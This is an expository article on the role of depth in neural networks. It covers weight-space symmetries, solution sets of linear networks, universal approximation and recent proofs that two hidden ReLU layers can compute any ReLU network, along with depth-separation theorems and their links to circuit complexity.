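# Is depth the source of deep learning's success? How depth changes the weight space of neural networks

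## What is being compared: depth, width and weight space

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers of simple computing units, and "deep" refers to the number of layers. Since the early 2010s such networks have become the dominant approach to speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation, and today's large language models are deep networks too. Researchers have debated for decades whether depth explains this success, without settling the question. *The role of depth* (2022), a chapter of NYU Tandon course notes, says that a full answer "remains elusive" and that theory offers little insight into why depth matters or whether networks need it at all.

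The question is confusing for two reasons. A deeper network usually differs from the shallower one it is compared with in other ways too, such as having more weights. The claim that "depth is the source of deep learning's success" can also mean several things, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Addressing either problem requires defining some terms.

### Networks and training

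A feedforward neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. The numbers pass through a sequence of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias, which counts as one more weight), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The usual choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

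The layers between input and output are hidden layers, and the width of a layer is the number of its neurons. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights (matrices), $b_1$ holds the biases and $\sigma$ applies ReLU to each neuron. A second hidden layer gives $W_3\,\sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2)$, and so on.

Below, depth always means the number of hidden layers. A single-layer network has none, a shallow network has one and a deep network has two or more. The NYU Tandon course notes call a network with one hidden layer "depth-2" because it has two weight matrices, while the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it "1-layer". Some authors also call a network with no hidden layer "shallow". These differences make it easy to mistake a theorem about one hidden layer for a theorem about two.

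Training starts from random weights. The training set pairs inputs with the right outputs, and the training loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, often the sum of the squared differences. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The ultimate goal is accuracy on test data, which are examples not used in training.

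### Weight space

Each setting of a network's weights is a point in its weight space, which has one dimension per weight, so a network with a million weights has a million-dimensional weight space. The training loss gives each point a height, which makes a landscape, and gradient descent moves downhill on it. The solution set is all the points that meet a stated standard, such as zero training loss or 95% accuracy on test data.

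Different points in weight space can give exactly the same function. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) therefore splits the loss into two steps, one from weights to functions and one from functions to loss. The second step is almost always convex (bowl-shaped), but the combined map from weights to loss is not.

The simplest way to change a network's weights without changing its function is to reorder the neurons in a hidden layer. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, only changes the order in which the next layer adds the same numbers. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ such arrangements, and these counts multiply across layers, so three hidden layers of four neurons each give $24 \times 24 \times 24 = 13{,}824$ points in weight space that compute the same function.

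Rescaling is the other standard way to change a network's weights without changing its function. ReLU satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $c$, so doubling the weights and bias leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it gives the same function. Since $c$ can be any positive number, each hidden neuron contributes a curve of equivalent settings. Reordering works for every nonlinearity, but rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that both kinds of symmetry affect the landscape. Continuous symmetries such as rescaling turn a solution into a connected set of solutions, while discrete ones such as reordering create separate copies of it across the space.

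### Weights that multiply to one

The smallest example of how depth and width affect a solution set uses linear networks, which have no ReLU, with one input and one output. Their task is to return the input unchanged.

With a single weight and no hidden layer, the network computes $wx$, and the only solution is $w = 1$. Adding a hidden layer of one neuron gives $w_2w_1x$, and every pair with $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a solution. These pairs form a hyperbola with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

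In a chain of $L$ weights whose product must be 1, the first $L-1$ weights can take any nonzero values, and the last must then be one divided by their product. The solutions therefore form a surface of dimension $L-1$. This surface has $2^{L-1}$ separate pieces, one for each combination of signs of the first $L-1$ weights, because a weight cannot change sign without passing through zero, which would make the product 0.

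Suppose the hidden layer is widened instead. With two hidden neurons, the network computes $(a_1w_1 + a_2w_2)x$, and the solutions are the pairs of vectors $a$ and $w$ whose inner product is 1. This set is connected. For example, one path starts at $a_1 = w_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = w_2 = 0$. First, $w_2$ rises to 1, which doesn't change the function because $a_2$ is zero. Then $a_1$ falls to 0 while $a_2$ rises to 1, so that their sum stays at 1. Because $a_1$ is now zero, $w_1$ can move from 1 through zero to $-1$. Finally, $a_1$ falls to $-1$ while $a_2$ returns to 0. The path takes neuron 1 from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, which lie on different branches of the hyperbola, and the network computes the same function throughout.

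Trager and colleagues proved a general rule for linear networks. Let $b$ be the number of hidden layers that are as narrow as the narrowest layer in the network, counting input and output. If the target has full rank, meaning it is as complex as the narrowest layer permits, the solution set has $2^b$ separate pieces. In the scalar chain, every hidden layer is as narrow as the input, so there are $2^{L-1}$ pieces. The layer of two neurons is wider than the input, so there is $2^0 = 1$ piece. Targets of lower rank always have connected solution sets. For example, if the two weights in a chain must multiply to 0, the solutions are the two axes of the plane, which cross at the origin.

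So width joins pieces only where a hidden layer is wider than the narrowest layer. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) studied linear networks in which all layers, including input and output, have the same width and the target is invertible. They found $2^{L-1}$ pieces whatever the width, because an invertible matrix has a positive or a negative determinant and cannot pass from one to the other without becoming non-invertible. With at least two neurons per layer, though, reordering neurons carries any piece onto any other. In a chain of three weights, adding a skip connection, which carries the input past two of the weights and adds it back in, reduced the number of pieces from four to three.

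Something similar holds for nonlinear networks. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) considers networks with smooth activation functions (not ReLU) that have just enough neurons to reach zero loss, and whose zero-loss solution is unique except for the order of the neurons. The reorderings of this solution are isolated points in weight space, and a network with three hidden layers of four neurons has 13,824 of them. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer connects them all.

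The rise in dimension is less specific to depth than the scalar chain suggests. A chain of four weights has a three-dimensional solution set, and so does a hidden layer of two neurons, which also has four weights. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that with $n$ weights, $d$ training examples and a smooth activation function, the points of zero loss, if there are any, typically form a surface of dimension $n-d$, so each extra weight adds a dimension wherever it is in the network.

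Volume measures the size of a set of weights, which dimension and the number of pieces do not. Volume here means the probability that weights drawn at random from a stated distribution fall in the set. Exact solutions have probability zero, so approximate solutions must count too. Suppose each weight is drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a network counts as a solution if its overall multiplier is between 0.9 and 1.1.

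| Network | Weights | Dimension of exact solutions | Pieces | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.8% |
| One hidden layer, one neuron | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7% |
| Two hidden layers, one neuron each | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Three hidden layers, one neuron each | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| One hidden layer, two neurons | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.7% |

Each added layer gives the chain one more dimension and twice as many pieces, and makes random weights less likely to solve the task. With four weights, the wide network is about three times as likely to solve the task as the deep chain. I would not read much into this ranking for real networks, since the figures depend on the target and the distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the volume is 2.2% for one weight and 0.3% for two.

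Similar measurements exist for ReLU networks, though of a different property. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) studied how often random weights can be changed without changing the function, in ways other than reordering and rescaling neurons. This can easily happen after the first hidden layer, where neurons receive only nonnegative inputs. If a neuron's weights and bias there are all negative, it outputs zero for every input, and small changes to them have no effect. For each network shape, they drew 5,000 random settings of the weights and estimated in how many independent ways small changes could alter the function. Reaching the maximum indicates that reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. With three hidden layers, 25%, 48% and 66% of settings reached the maximum at widths of 5, 10 and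 15. With five hidden layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did.

In those runs the number of inputs grew with the width. With the number of inputs fixed at five, the share fell slightly with width, but it still fell with depth. So depth changes the map from weights to functions, at least at random weights before training. These results don't show whether the extra slack goes to good functions.

### Four claims in one

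The claim that depth explains deep learning's success may mean that deep networks can represent more. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* states that some functions need exponentially fewer neurons in a deeper network than in a shallow one. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) accepts this, but cautions that the ability to approximate any function "sheds little light on the success of deep learning". Even if good weights exist, training may not find them.

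A different claim is that deep networks train better, meaning that gradient descent reaches a lower loss, or the same loss sooner, when the computation is spread over several layers. This could be true even if a shallow network of the same size could represent the same function.

Many weight settings fit the training data equally well, but only some of them also do well on test data. In a deep network, these better settings may take up more of the solution set's volume, or lie where training tends to end up.

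Finally, deep networks may work well because layered functions happen to match the structure of photographs, speech and text. On this view, depth has no general advantage, and on other kinds of data it would either not help or do harm. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) leans towards this view, as it expects explanations of why networks train easily and generalise well to depend on properties of natural data.

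*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats what a network can represent, what training reaches and how well the result generalises as separate questions, each with its own assumptions. Evidence about one is not automatically evidence about another.

### What to hold fixed

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons between two others of that width adds about a million weights. If the larger network does better, the reason may be the extra weights rather than the extra layer. Keeping the number of weights fixed requires narrower layers, which changes the width. Depth therefore can't be varied alone, so researchers comparing networks of different depths have to state what they held fixed and what else changed.

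The training method also matters. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) compared shallow and deep networks of about 12 million weights on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the task is to identify the individual sounds. A shallow network with 8,000 hidden neurons had an error rate of 23.1%, and a deep one with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons had 21.9%. A shallow network with 400,000 neurons and about 180 million weights had an error rate of 23.6%, so a lack of weights did not explain why the smaller shallow network did worse than the deep one.

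They then trained a shallow network of about 12 million weights to reproduce the combined outputs of nine deep networks instead of the original labels, and its error was 21.6%. A shallow network of that size could therefore represent a function as good as the deep network's, but ordinary training had failed to find it. On this task, the result is evidence against the representation claim and for the training claim. The comparison is a little unfair to the deep network, which was not trained on other networks' outputs, and the test set had only 24 speakers.

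The same trick did not work on images. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained every network with the same kind of teacher and searched carefully for good training settings. With 31.6 million weights, ordinary networks reached 70.2% accuracy with one hidden layer, 74.3% with two and 71.5% with five. At the same size, convolutional networks, whose neurons look at small patches and reuse the same weights across the whole image, kept improving as layers were added, from 87.7% with one convolutional layer to 92.6% with four. Even with only 1 million weights, a network with two convolutional layers reached 87.9%, slightly higher than the 31.6-million-weight network with one.

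Comparisons of solution sets also need a common standard of accuracy. In the scalar example, widening the accepted range from 0.9–1.1 to 0.5–1.5 raises the volume for a single weight from 4.8% to 24%. Zero training loss and 90% test accuracy also define different sets of weights, and a deep network could have a larger solution volume than a shallow one by the first standard but a smaller volume by the second.

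## From 1989: how many layers a network needs at all

Around 1990 a group of results called the universal approximation theorems seemed to show that one hidden layer was enough. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied shallow networks whose neurons use a continuous sigmoidal function $s$, one that climbs from 0 for very negative inputs to 1 for very positive ones. Take any continuous function $f$ of $n$ inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$. Cybenko proved that for some width $N$ and some weights,

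$$\Big|\,f(x)-\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,s(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\Big|<\varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ in that range. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem in the same year, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues extended the result to ReLU and to practically every other nonlinearity that is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a weighted sum of cubics is still a cubic, however many neurons contribute to it.

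In a ReLU network with one input, each hidden neuron adds one bend to a graph made of straight segments, so a wide enough layer can follow any curve. Ten neurons can match $x^2$ at eleven evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, with a largest error of 0.0025 in between. Twenty neurons cut the error to a quarter of that.

These theorems don't limit the width, which depends on the function and the tolerance. UC San Diego's *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* points out that with one hidden layer, no single width works for all continuous functions, even with a free choice of nonlinearity. With two hidden layers, there is a nonlinearity for which a width proportional to the number of inputs is enough. The theorems also show only that good weights exist, and training may not find them, as happened in Ba and Caruana's speech experiment.

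### The maximum function

One hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, so to find out whether extra layers make new functions available, we can instead ask which functions a network can represent exactly. The network must then equal the target on every input, however large.

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. The input space divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, the function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant on each region, and the pieces join without jumps. In 2018 Raman Arora and colleagues showed the converse, that for every such function there is a ReLU network that computes it. The remaining question is how many hidden layers that network needs when width is unlimited.

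Most of the work on this question concerns one function, the maximum of $n$ numbers. For two numbers, a single hidden layer of three neurons is enough:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\sigma(x_1)-\sigma(-x_1)+\sigma(x_2-x_1).$$

The first two terms add up to $x_1$, and the third adds the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, if it does. For more numbers, the obvious method is a knockout tournament. One hidden layer finds the larger number in each pair, the next layer pairs up the winners, and so on. Each layer halves the numbers left, so the tournament takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten numbers take four layers and nine pairwise maxima. Counting the two neurons that pass an unpaired number through a layer, the network has 31 neurons.

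Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that any continuous piecewise linear function of $d$ inputs is a sum of maxima, some with a minus sign, each taken over $d+1$ weighted sums of the inputs. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-\max(x_1,x_2)$. A network for the maximum of $d+1$ numbers therefore gives a network of the same depth for every such function. The new network runs copies of the maximum network side by side, with the weighted sums built into the first layer's weights and the signs into the output weights. The tournament computes the maximum in $\lceil\log_2(d+1)\rceil$ hidden layers, so that many are always enough. A ReLU network with 1,000 inputs and a hundred hidden layers could be rewritten with ten.

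One hidden layer is not always enough. Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu proved in 2017 that computing the maximum of three numbers exactly takes two. If one of the numbers is fixed at 0, the maximum is $\max(0,x,y)$, which forms a surface over the plane. The surface has three creases, where the largest number changes from one to another, and each crease is a half-line that starts at the origin. But a neuron in a network with one hidden layer makes a crease along an entire straight line, equally sharp all the way along. If several neurons share a line, their creases add up to another uniform crease or cancel everywhere, so no sum of them can stop at the origin.

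In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that the tournament is optimal, meaning that $k$ hidden layers can never compute the maximum of $2^k+1$ numbers, whatever the width. The case $k=1$ is the result for three numbers, so the first open case was five numbers in two hidden layers.

Several partial results supported the conjecture. In 2023 Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho proved it for networks whose weights are whole numbers. In 2025 Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert showed that networks whose weights are decimal fractions need at least $\lceil\log_3 n\rceil$ hidden layers. But without such restrictions on the weights, nobody had found a function that needs more than two hidden layers.

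### From five numbers to all of them

The conjecture failed at its first open case. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, wrote the maximum of five numbers $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ as

$$\tfrac12\big(A+B+C+D+E-S_{ac}-S_{ad}-S_{bc}-S_{bd}\big),$$

in which two hidden layers can compute every term. The last column gives the values for the inputs 7, 1, 5, 2 and 3.

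| Term | Largest of | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $2e,\ a+b,\ \max(a,c)+\max(a,d)$ | 14 |
| $B$ | $2e,\ a+b,\ \max(b,c)+\max(b,d)$ | 8 |
| $C$ | $2e,\ c+d,\ \max(a,c)+\max(b,c)$ | 12 |
| $D$ | $2e,\ c+d,\ \max(a,d)+\max(b,d)$ | 9 |
| $E$ | $2e,\ a+b,\ c+d$ | 8 |
| $S_{ac},S_{ad},S_{bc},S_{bd}$ | $2e,\ a+b,\ c+d$, and the sum of the two numbers in the subscript | 12, 9, 8, 8 |

The positive terms add up to 51 and the negative ones to 37, and half the difference is 7. The formula always gives the largest number. When $a$ is the largest, $B$ equals $S_{bc}$, $C$ equals $S_{ac}$, $D$ equals $S_{ad}$ and $E$ equals $S_{bd}$, so these terms cancel and leave only $A$, which equals $2a$. By symmetry, the same happens for $b$, $c$ and $d$. If $e$ is the largest, all nine terms equal $2e$, and subtracting the four negative terms from the five positive ones leaves $2e$.

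The tournament only compares numbers, whereas this formula also adds and subtracts maxima, which a network can do without extra layers. Bakaev and colleagues applied the trick repeatedly to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers in $\lceil\log_3(n-2)\rceil+1$ hidden layers.

In July 2026 a computer search went further, finding networks with two hidden layers that compute the maximum of up to twelve numbers. Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, looked for a weighted sum of building blocks from a fixed family that equals the maximum. Each block is a two-layer network that computes the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, they could average the blocks over all orders and check only inputs sorted from smallest to largest. On sorted inputs, every pairwise maximum is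 the later of the two numbers, which left a finite system of linear equations for the weights that the computer solved in exact fractions. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers are always enough.

Searching could not prove that, because the systems grow too fast. In August, Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, found different solutions for five to eight numbers. Eight numbers required solving 21,953 equations in 193,623 unknowns, and the systems for nine and ten were too large for them to solve exactly. They still called the general question "completely open".

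Two months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*. They proved that a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of any number of inputs, and can therefore reproduce any ReLU network exactly. Surya Tallavarjula and Seyed Ali Rastegar proved the same theorem at about the same time, as did Zimmermann (2026) in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*.

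AI models did part of the mathematics. Brunck and colleagues gave two proofs. For the more direct one, they planned the argument, and Claude Opus 5.5 worked through small cases, found the pattern and proposed the concrete construction. The model then wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. Zimmermann found his results by using AI coding tools to search for proofs in Lean.

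The table shows how many numbers each method can handle at a given depth, and the depth it needs for 1,000 numbers.

| Method | Two hidden layers | Three | Four | Layers for 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 4 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Bakaev and colleagues | 5 | 11 | 29 | 8 |
| Rueß and colleagues | 12 | 72 | 432 | 5 |
| Brunck and colleagues | any | any | any | 2 |

In the strictest sense, then, adding depth lets a network represent more functions only up to the second hidden layer. A network with no hidden layer computes only weighted sums plus a constant. One hidden layer adds many functions but not the maximum of three numbers, and two hidden layers are enough to compute everything that a ReLU network of any depth can. Any benefit of further layers must come from something else, such as needing fewer neurons or being easier to train.

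### Why two layers are enough

The proofs turn networks into shapes. A polytope is a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a segment, a triangle, a cube or one of their higher-dimensional relatives. Each polytope $P$ has a support function,

$$h_P(x)=\max_{p\in P}\,p\cdot x,$$

which measures how far $P$ reaches in the direction $x$. The largest value always occurs at a corner. If the corners are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the support function is $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$. The maximum of three numbers therefore corresponds to a triangle, that of four numbers to a tetrahedron, and that of $n$ numbers to the $(n-1)$-dimensional version, called a simplex.

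Operations on functions become operations on shapes. Adding two support functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, and taking the larger of two support functions corresponds to wrapping the two shapes in the smallest dent-free shape that contains both. A pairwise maximum is a segment, so one hidden layer can add up segments. Two segments in different directions give a parallelogram, and three usually give a slanted box, or parallelepiped. A second hidden layer can wrap two such sums together. The simplest interesting result is a pyramid, which wraps a single point $g$, its tip, together with a parallelepiped, its base:

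$$\max\Big(g\cdot x,\ \sum_i\max(a_i\cdot x,\ b_i\cdot x)\Big).$$

Cutting a shape into pieces also takes no extra layers. If a cut divides a polytope in two, the support function of the whole is the sum of the pieces' support functions minus that of the face they share. For example, cutting the segment from 0 to 2 at 1 gives $\max(0,2x)=\max(0,x)+\max(x,2x)-x$. Output weights can be negative, so a network can subtract the shared faces. The problem is then to build a simplex by adding and subtracting pyramids.

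The formula for five numbers came from a puzzle of this kind. Bakaev and colleagues cut a tetrahedron into four pyramids, each with a rhombus as its base. Adding a fifth corner to the tetrahedron stretches the tip of each pyramid into a segment. Each piece becomes the smallest convex shape containing a segment and a rhombus, which still takes only two hidden layers. The four pieces are the terms $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ of the formula, and the other five terms account for the faces they share.

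The direct proof by Brunck and colleagues covers every $n$ by induction. They only need to build the simplex up to an error made of lower-dimensional shapes, because those shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, for which two-layer networks already exist.

The construction enlarges the simplex by a factor of $n$, centres it at the origin, and cuts it according to the signs of the coordinates. For three numbers, the enlarged triangle has nine times the original area, and the cuts divide it into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms, each with twice the original area. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so they count as lower-dimensional and go into the error. In general, the pieces with exactly one negative coordinate are copies of the original simplex, and all the other pieces are sums of lower-dimensional simplices.

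The last step is to replace the pieces with pyramids. There is one pyramid for each choice of a coordinate, an ordering of the other $n-1$ coordinates, and a subset of $n-2$ positions in that ordering. The pyramids overlap heavily, and each has a plus or minus sign that depends on the size of the subset. To find their signed sum at a given point, read the point's other coordinates in the chosen order as steps up and down. The signs cancel every ordering except those that step up whenever the running total is below its final level and down whenever it is above. The number of surviving orderings depends only on how many of the point's coordinates are positive, so the signed sum is constant on each piece of the enlarged simplex. Collecting the $n$ copies of the original simplex gives $n!$ times its support function, up to sign and the lower-dimensional error. Dividing by $n!$ gives the maximum.

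Their other proof uses homological algebra, the algebra of shapes and their boundaries, to show that if pyramids can be combined to form every face of a simplex, they can also fill its interior.

### The price of two layers

The choices in the direct construction multiply to $n!\times2^{n-2}$ pyramids. For ten numbers, that is $3{,}628{,}800\times256$, or about 929 million pyramids, while the tournament needs only nine pairwise maxima. This count leaves out the networks that correct the lower-dimensional error. Zimmermann's complete network for ten numbers has 56 neurons in the first hidden layer and up to about 1.25 trillion in the second. For large $n$, even calculating the weights is impractical.

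The weights also need more precision than the tournament's. Brunck and colleagues divide by $n!$, and some such division is unavoidable. Myrisiotis (2026) notes in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* that the results on restricted weights still hold after the collapse. With whole-number weights, $K$ hidden layers can compute the maximum of $n$ numbers if and only if $n\le 2^K$. Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, which are also decimal fractions, so by the bound of Averkov and colleagues, a network with such weights needs at least three hidden layers to compute the exact maximum of ten numbers. Rounding the two-layer network's weights would give only an approximation, which would depend on huge numbers of terms cancelling almost perfectly.

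Much smaller two-layer networks may exist. For six numbers, Rueß and colleagues needed only four kinds of building block, not counting reorderings of the inputs. For ten numbers, Shunqi Lu proved in 2026 that the first hidden layer needs at least 32 neurons, compared with 15 in the first layer of the tournament. But Zimmermann found no lower bound on the second layer that grows with $n$, and Myrisiotis reports that none of the three known constructions has been shown to keep total size, counting the digits of the weights, within polynomial growth. The maximum therefore doesn't yet prove that two-layer networks must be very large. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) does construct other functions for which removing a single layer requires exponentially many neurons.

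## From 2014: how many neurons an extra layer saves

Theorists defended depth by the number of neurons it saves long before anyone proved that two hidden layers can represent everything. Soon after deep networks began to win speech and image recognition contests around 2012, several papers argued that a deep network could compute with few neurons what a shallow one could compute only with a great many.

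The argument began by counting the regions on which a ReLU network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, since their number is a rough measure of how complicated the network's function can be. With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off across a straight line, and $N$ lines divide the plane into at most $1+N+N(N-1)/2$ regions, so a single hidden layer of 40 neurons gives at most 821.

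Further layers can do better by folding. Suppose the first layer sends several separate regions of the input onto the same set of values. Any cut that the next layer makes in those values then appears in every one of the regions. Razvan Pascanu and colleagues used this idea in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), and Guido Montúfar and colleagues strengthened it in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). They proved that $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, with $n_0$ inputs, can produce on the order of

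$$\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{(L-1)n_0} n^{n_0}$$

regions or more. This number grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. By the exact form of the bound, four layers of ten neurons can cut the plane into at least 875,000 regions. The deep network does have more weights than the single layer of 40 neurons, 371 against 161. But a single layer of 92 neurons has about as many weights as the deep network and still gives at most 4,279 regions.

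### The sawtooth

A function can have many regions and still be almost flat, so counting regions doesn't prove that a shallow network must get the answers wrong. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, closed this gap with a function of a single input. It starts from the tent map,

$$T(x)=2\,\sigma(x)-4\,\sigma\!\left(x-\tfrac12\right),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. One hidden layer of two neurons computes it.

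Applying $T$ to its own output gives two tents. As $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ goes from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ draws a complete tent. As $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $T(x)$ goes back from 1 to 0, and $T(T(x))$ draws a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents and the steepness of their sides. Ten applications take ten hidden layers of two neurons each and give a sawtooth with 1,024 straight pieces and 1,023 bends between them. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so the network needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce the same sawtooth, compared with 20 in the deep network.

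The sawtooth is also hard to approximate, and the proof only requires counting linear pieces. Adding a function with $p$ pieces to one with $q$ pieces gives at most $p+q$ pieces, while composing them can give as many as $pq$. ReLU has two pieces, so a layer of width $m$ multiplies the number of pieces by at most $2m$, and a network with $l$ such layers has at most $(2m)^l$ pieces.

Next, take $n=2^k$ evenly spaced points, starting at 0, and label them 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The sawtooth made from $k$ tent maps passes through every label. Suppose another network has $t$ pieces, and count its answer as 1 when its output is at least ½. Its output crosses ½ at most $2t-1$ times, so its answers form at most $2t$ unbroken runs. Runs of one or two points cover at most $4t$ points altogether. Every longer run gets at least a third of its points wrong, because the labels alternate while the answer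 stays the same. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least

$$\frac{n-4t}{3n}.$$

With $k=20$ there are 1,048,576 points, and any network with at most 131,072 pieces misclassifies at least one in six of them. This includes networks with one hidden layer of 131,071 neurons, two of 181 each, or three of 25 each. The deep network, with 20 layers of two neurons each, classifies every point correctly.

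These figures show how quickly the obstacle shrinks once there is a second hidden layer. A wider layer can compute several tent maps at once, so the same sawtooth with 1,024 pieces has versions at many depths:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 1,153 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 61 |

Most of the saving in neurons comes from the second layer, and going from five layers to ten saves none. Accordingly, Telgarsky's lower bound separates networks of very different depths. His stronger 2016 theorem compares networks with about $k^3$ layers to networks with about $k$. The theorem also applies to some convolutional networks and boosted decision trees, as *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* points out, but it doesn't show how many neurons a single extra layer saves.

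### One hidden layer against two

Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir showed in 2016 that one extra layer can exponentially reduce the width a network needs. Their function depends approximately only on the input's distance from the origin and oscillates as that distance grows. Two hidden layers can approximate it with a width that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs $d$. The squared distance is $x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2$, so the first layer can approximate each square separately and the second can apply a function of one variable to their sum.

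A network with one hidden layer needs a width exponential in $d$ to get the average squared error below a certain constant, however large its weights are. The target varies in every direction but each neuron varies in only one, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Eldan and Shamir used Fourier analysis to turn this intuition into a proof.

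Their theorem depends on an unusual, heavy-tailed distribution of inputs, in which probability falls off slowly with distance from the origin. Cutting off the tail would break the proof, because a network with unlimited weights could have nearly all its error there. Amit Daniely found a separation in 2017 with inputs in a bounded region, but his proof requires the shallow network's weights to be at most $2^d$. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to functions with gentle slopes on a ball of radius 1, but its result also doesn't cover shallow networks with exponentially large weights.

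The choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of function. Daniel Hsu and colleagues showed that when inputs are spread evenly over the cube from $-1$ to 1 in each coordinate, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function with gentle slopes to any fixed accuracy.

### The link to circuits

For ten years, nobody proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) gave a reason by linking the problem to threshold circuits. These are networks whose inputs are 0s and 1s and whose neurons output 1 if their weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove that deeper threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute more than shallower ones.

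Suppose that polynomial-width networks with $h\ge3$ hidden layers cannot approximate some function, while polynomial-width networks with some larger fixed number of layers can. Vardi and Shamir proved that threshold circuits with $h-2$ hidden layers are then weaker than some deeper threshold circuits. They rebuild the deep network so that its early layers round the inputs and write them in binary, its middle layers do the arithmetic with threshold neurons, and its last layer converts the result back into an ordinary number. If a threshold circuit with $h-2$ hidden layers could replace the middle layers, the whole network would need at most $h$ hidden layers, contradicting the assumption.

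The theorem assumes fairly ordinary data and a function that does not take huge values. Almost all inputs must lie within a distance of the origin that grows at most polynomially with $d$, and their probability must not be concentrated in extremely thin slices.

| Hidden layers in the smaller ReLU network | What a gap on ordinary data would prove |
|---|---|
| 2 | No known consequence for circuits |
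| 3 | Threshold circuits with one hidden layer and unrestricted weights are weaker than some deeper ones |
| 4 | The same for circuits with two hidden layers |
| 5 or more | The same for circuits with three or more, where a further obstacle applies |

Another obstacle comes from cryptography. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that most known methods for proving limits on what circuits can compute could also be used to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. Threshold circuits with three hidden layers can compute functions that cryptographers believe are pseudorandom, so those methods shouldn't work on these circuits.

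Vardi and Shamir also proved that if a function and the distribution of its inputs both depend only on distance from the origin, two hidden layers are enough to approximate the function whenever a deeper network can. Refining Eldan and Shamir's function would therefore not have shown a benefit from more than two hidden layers.

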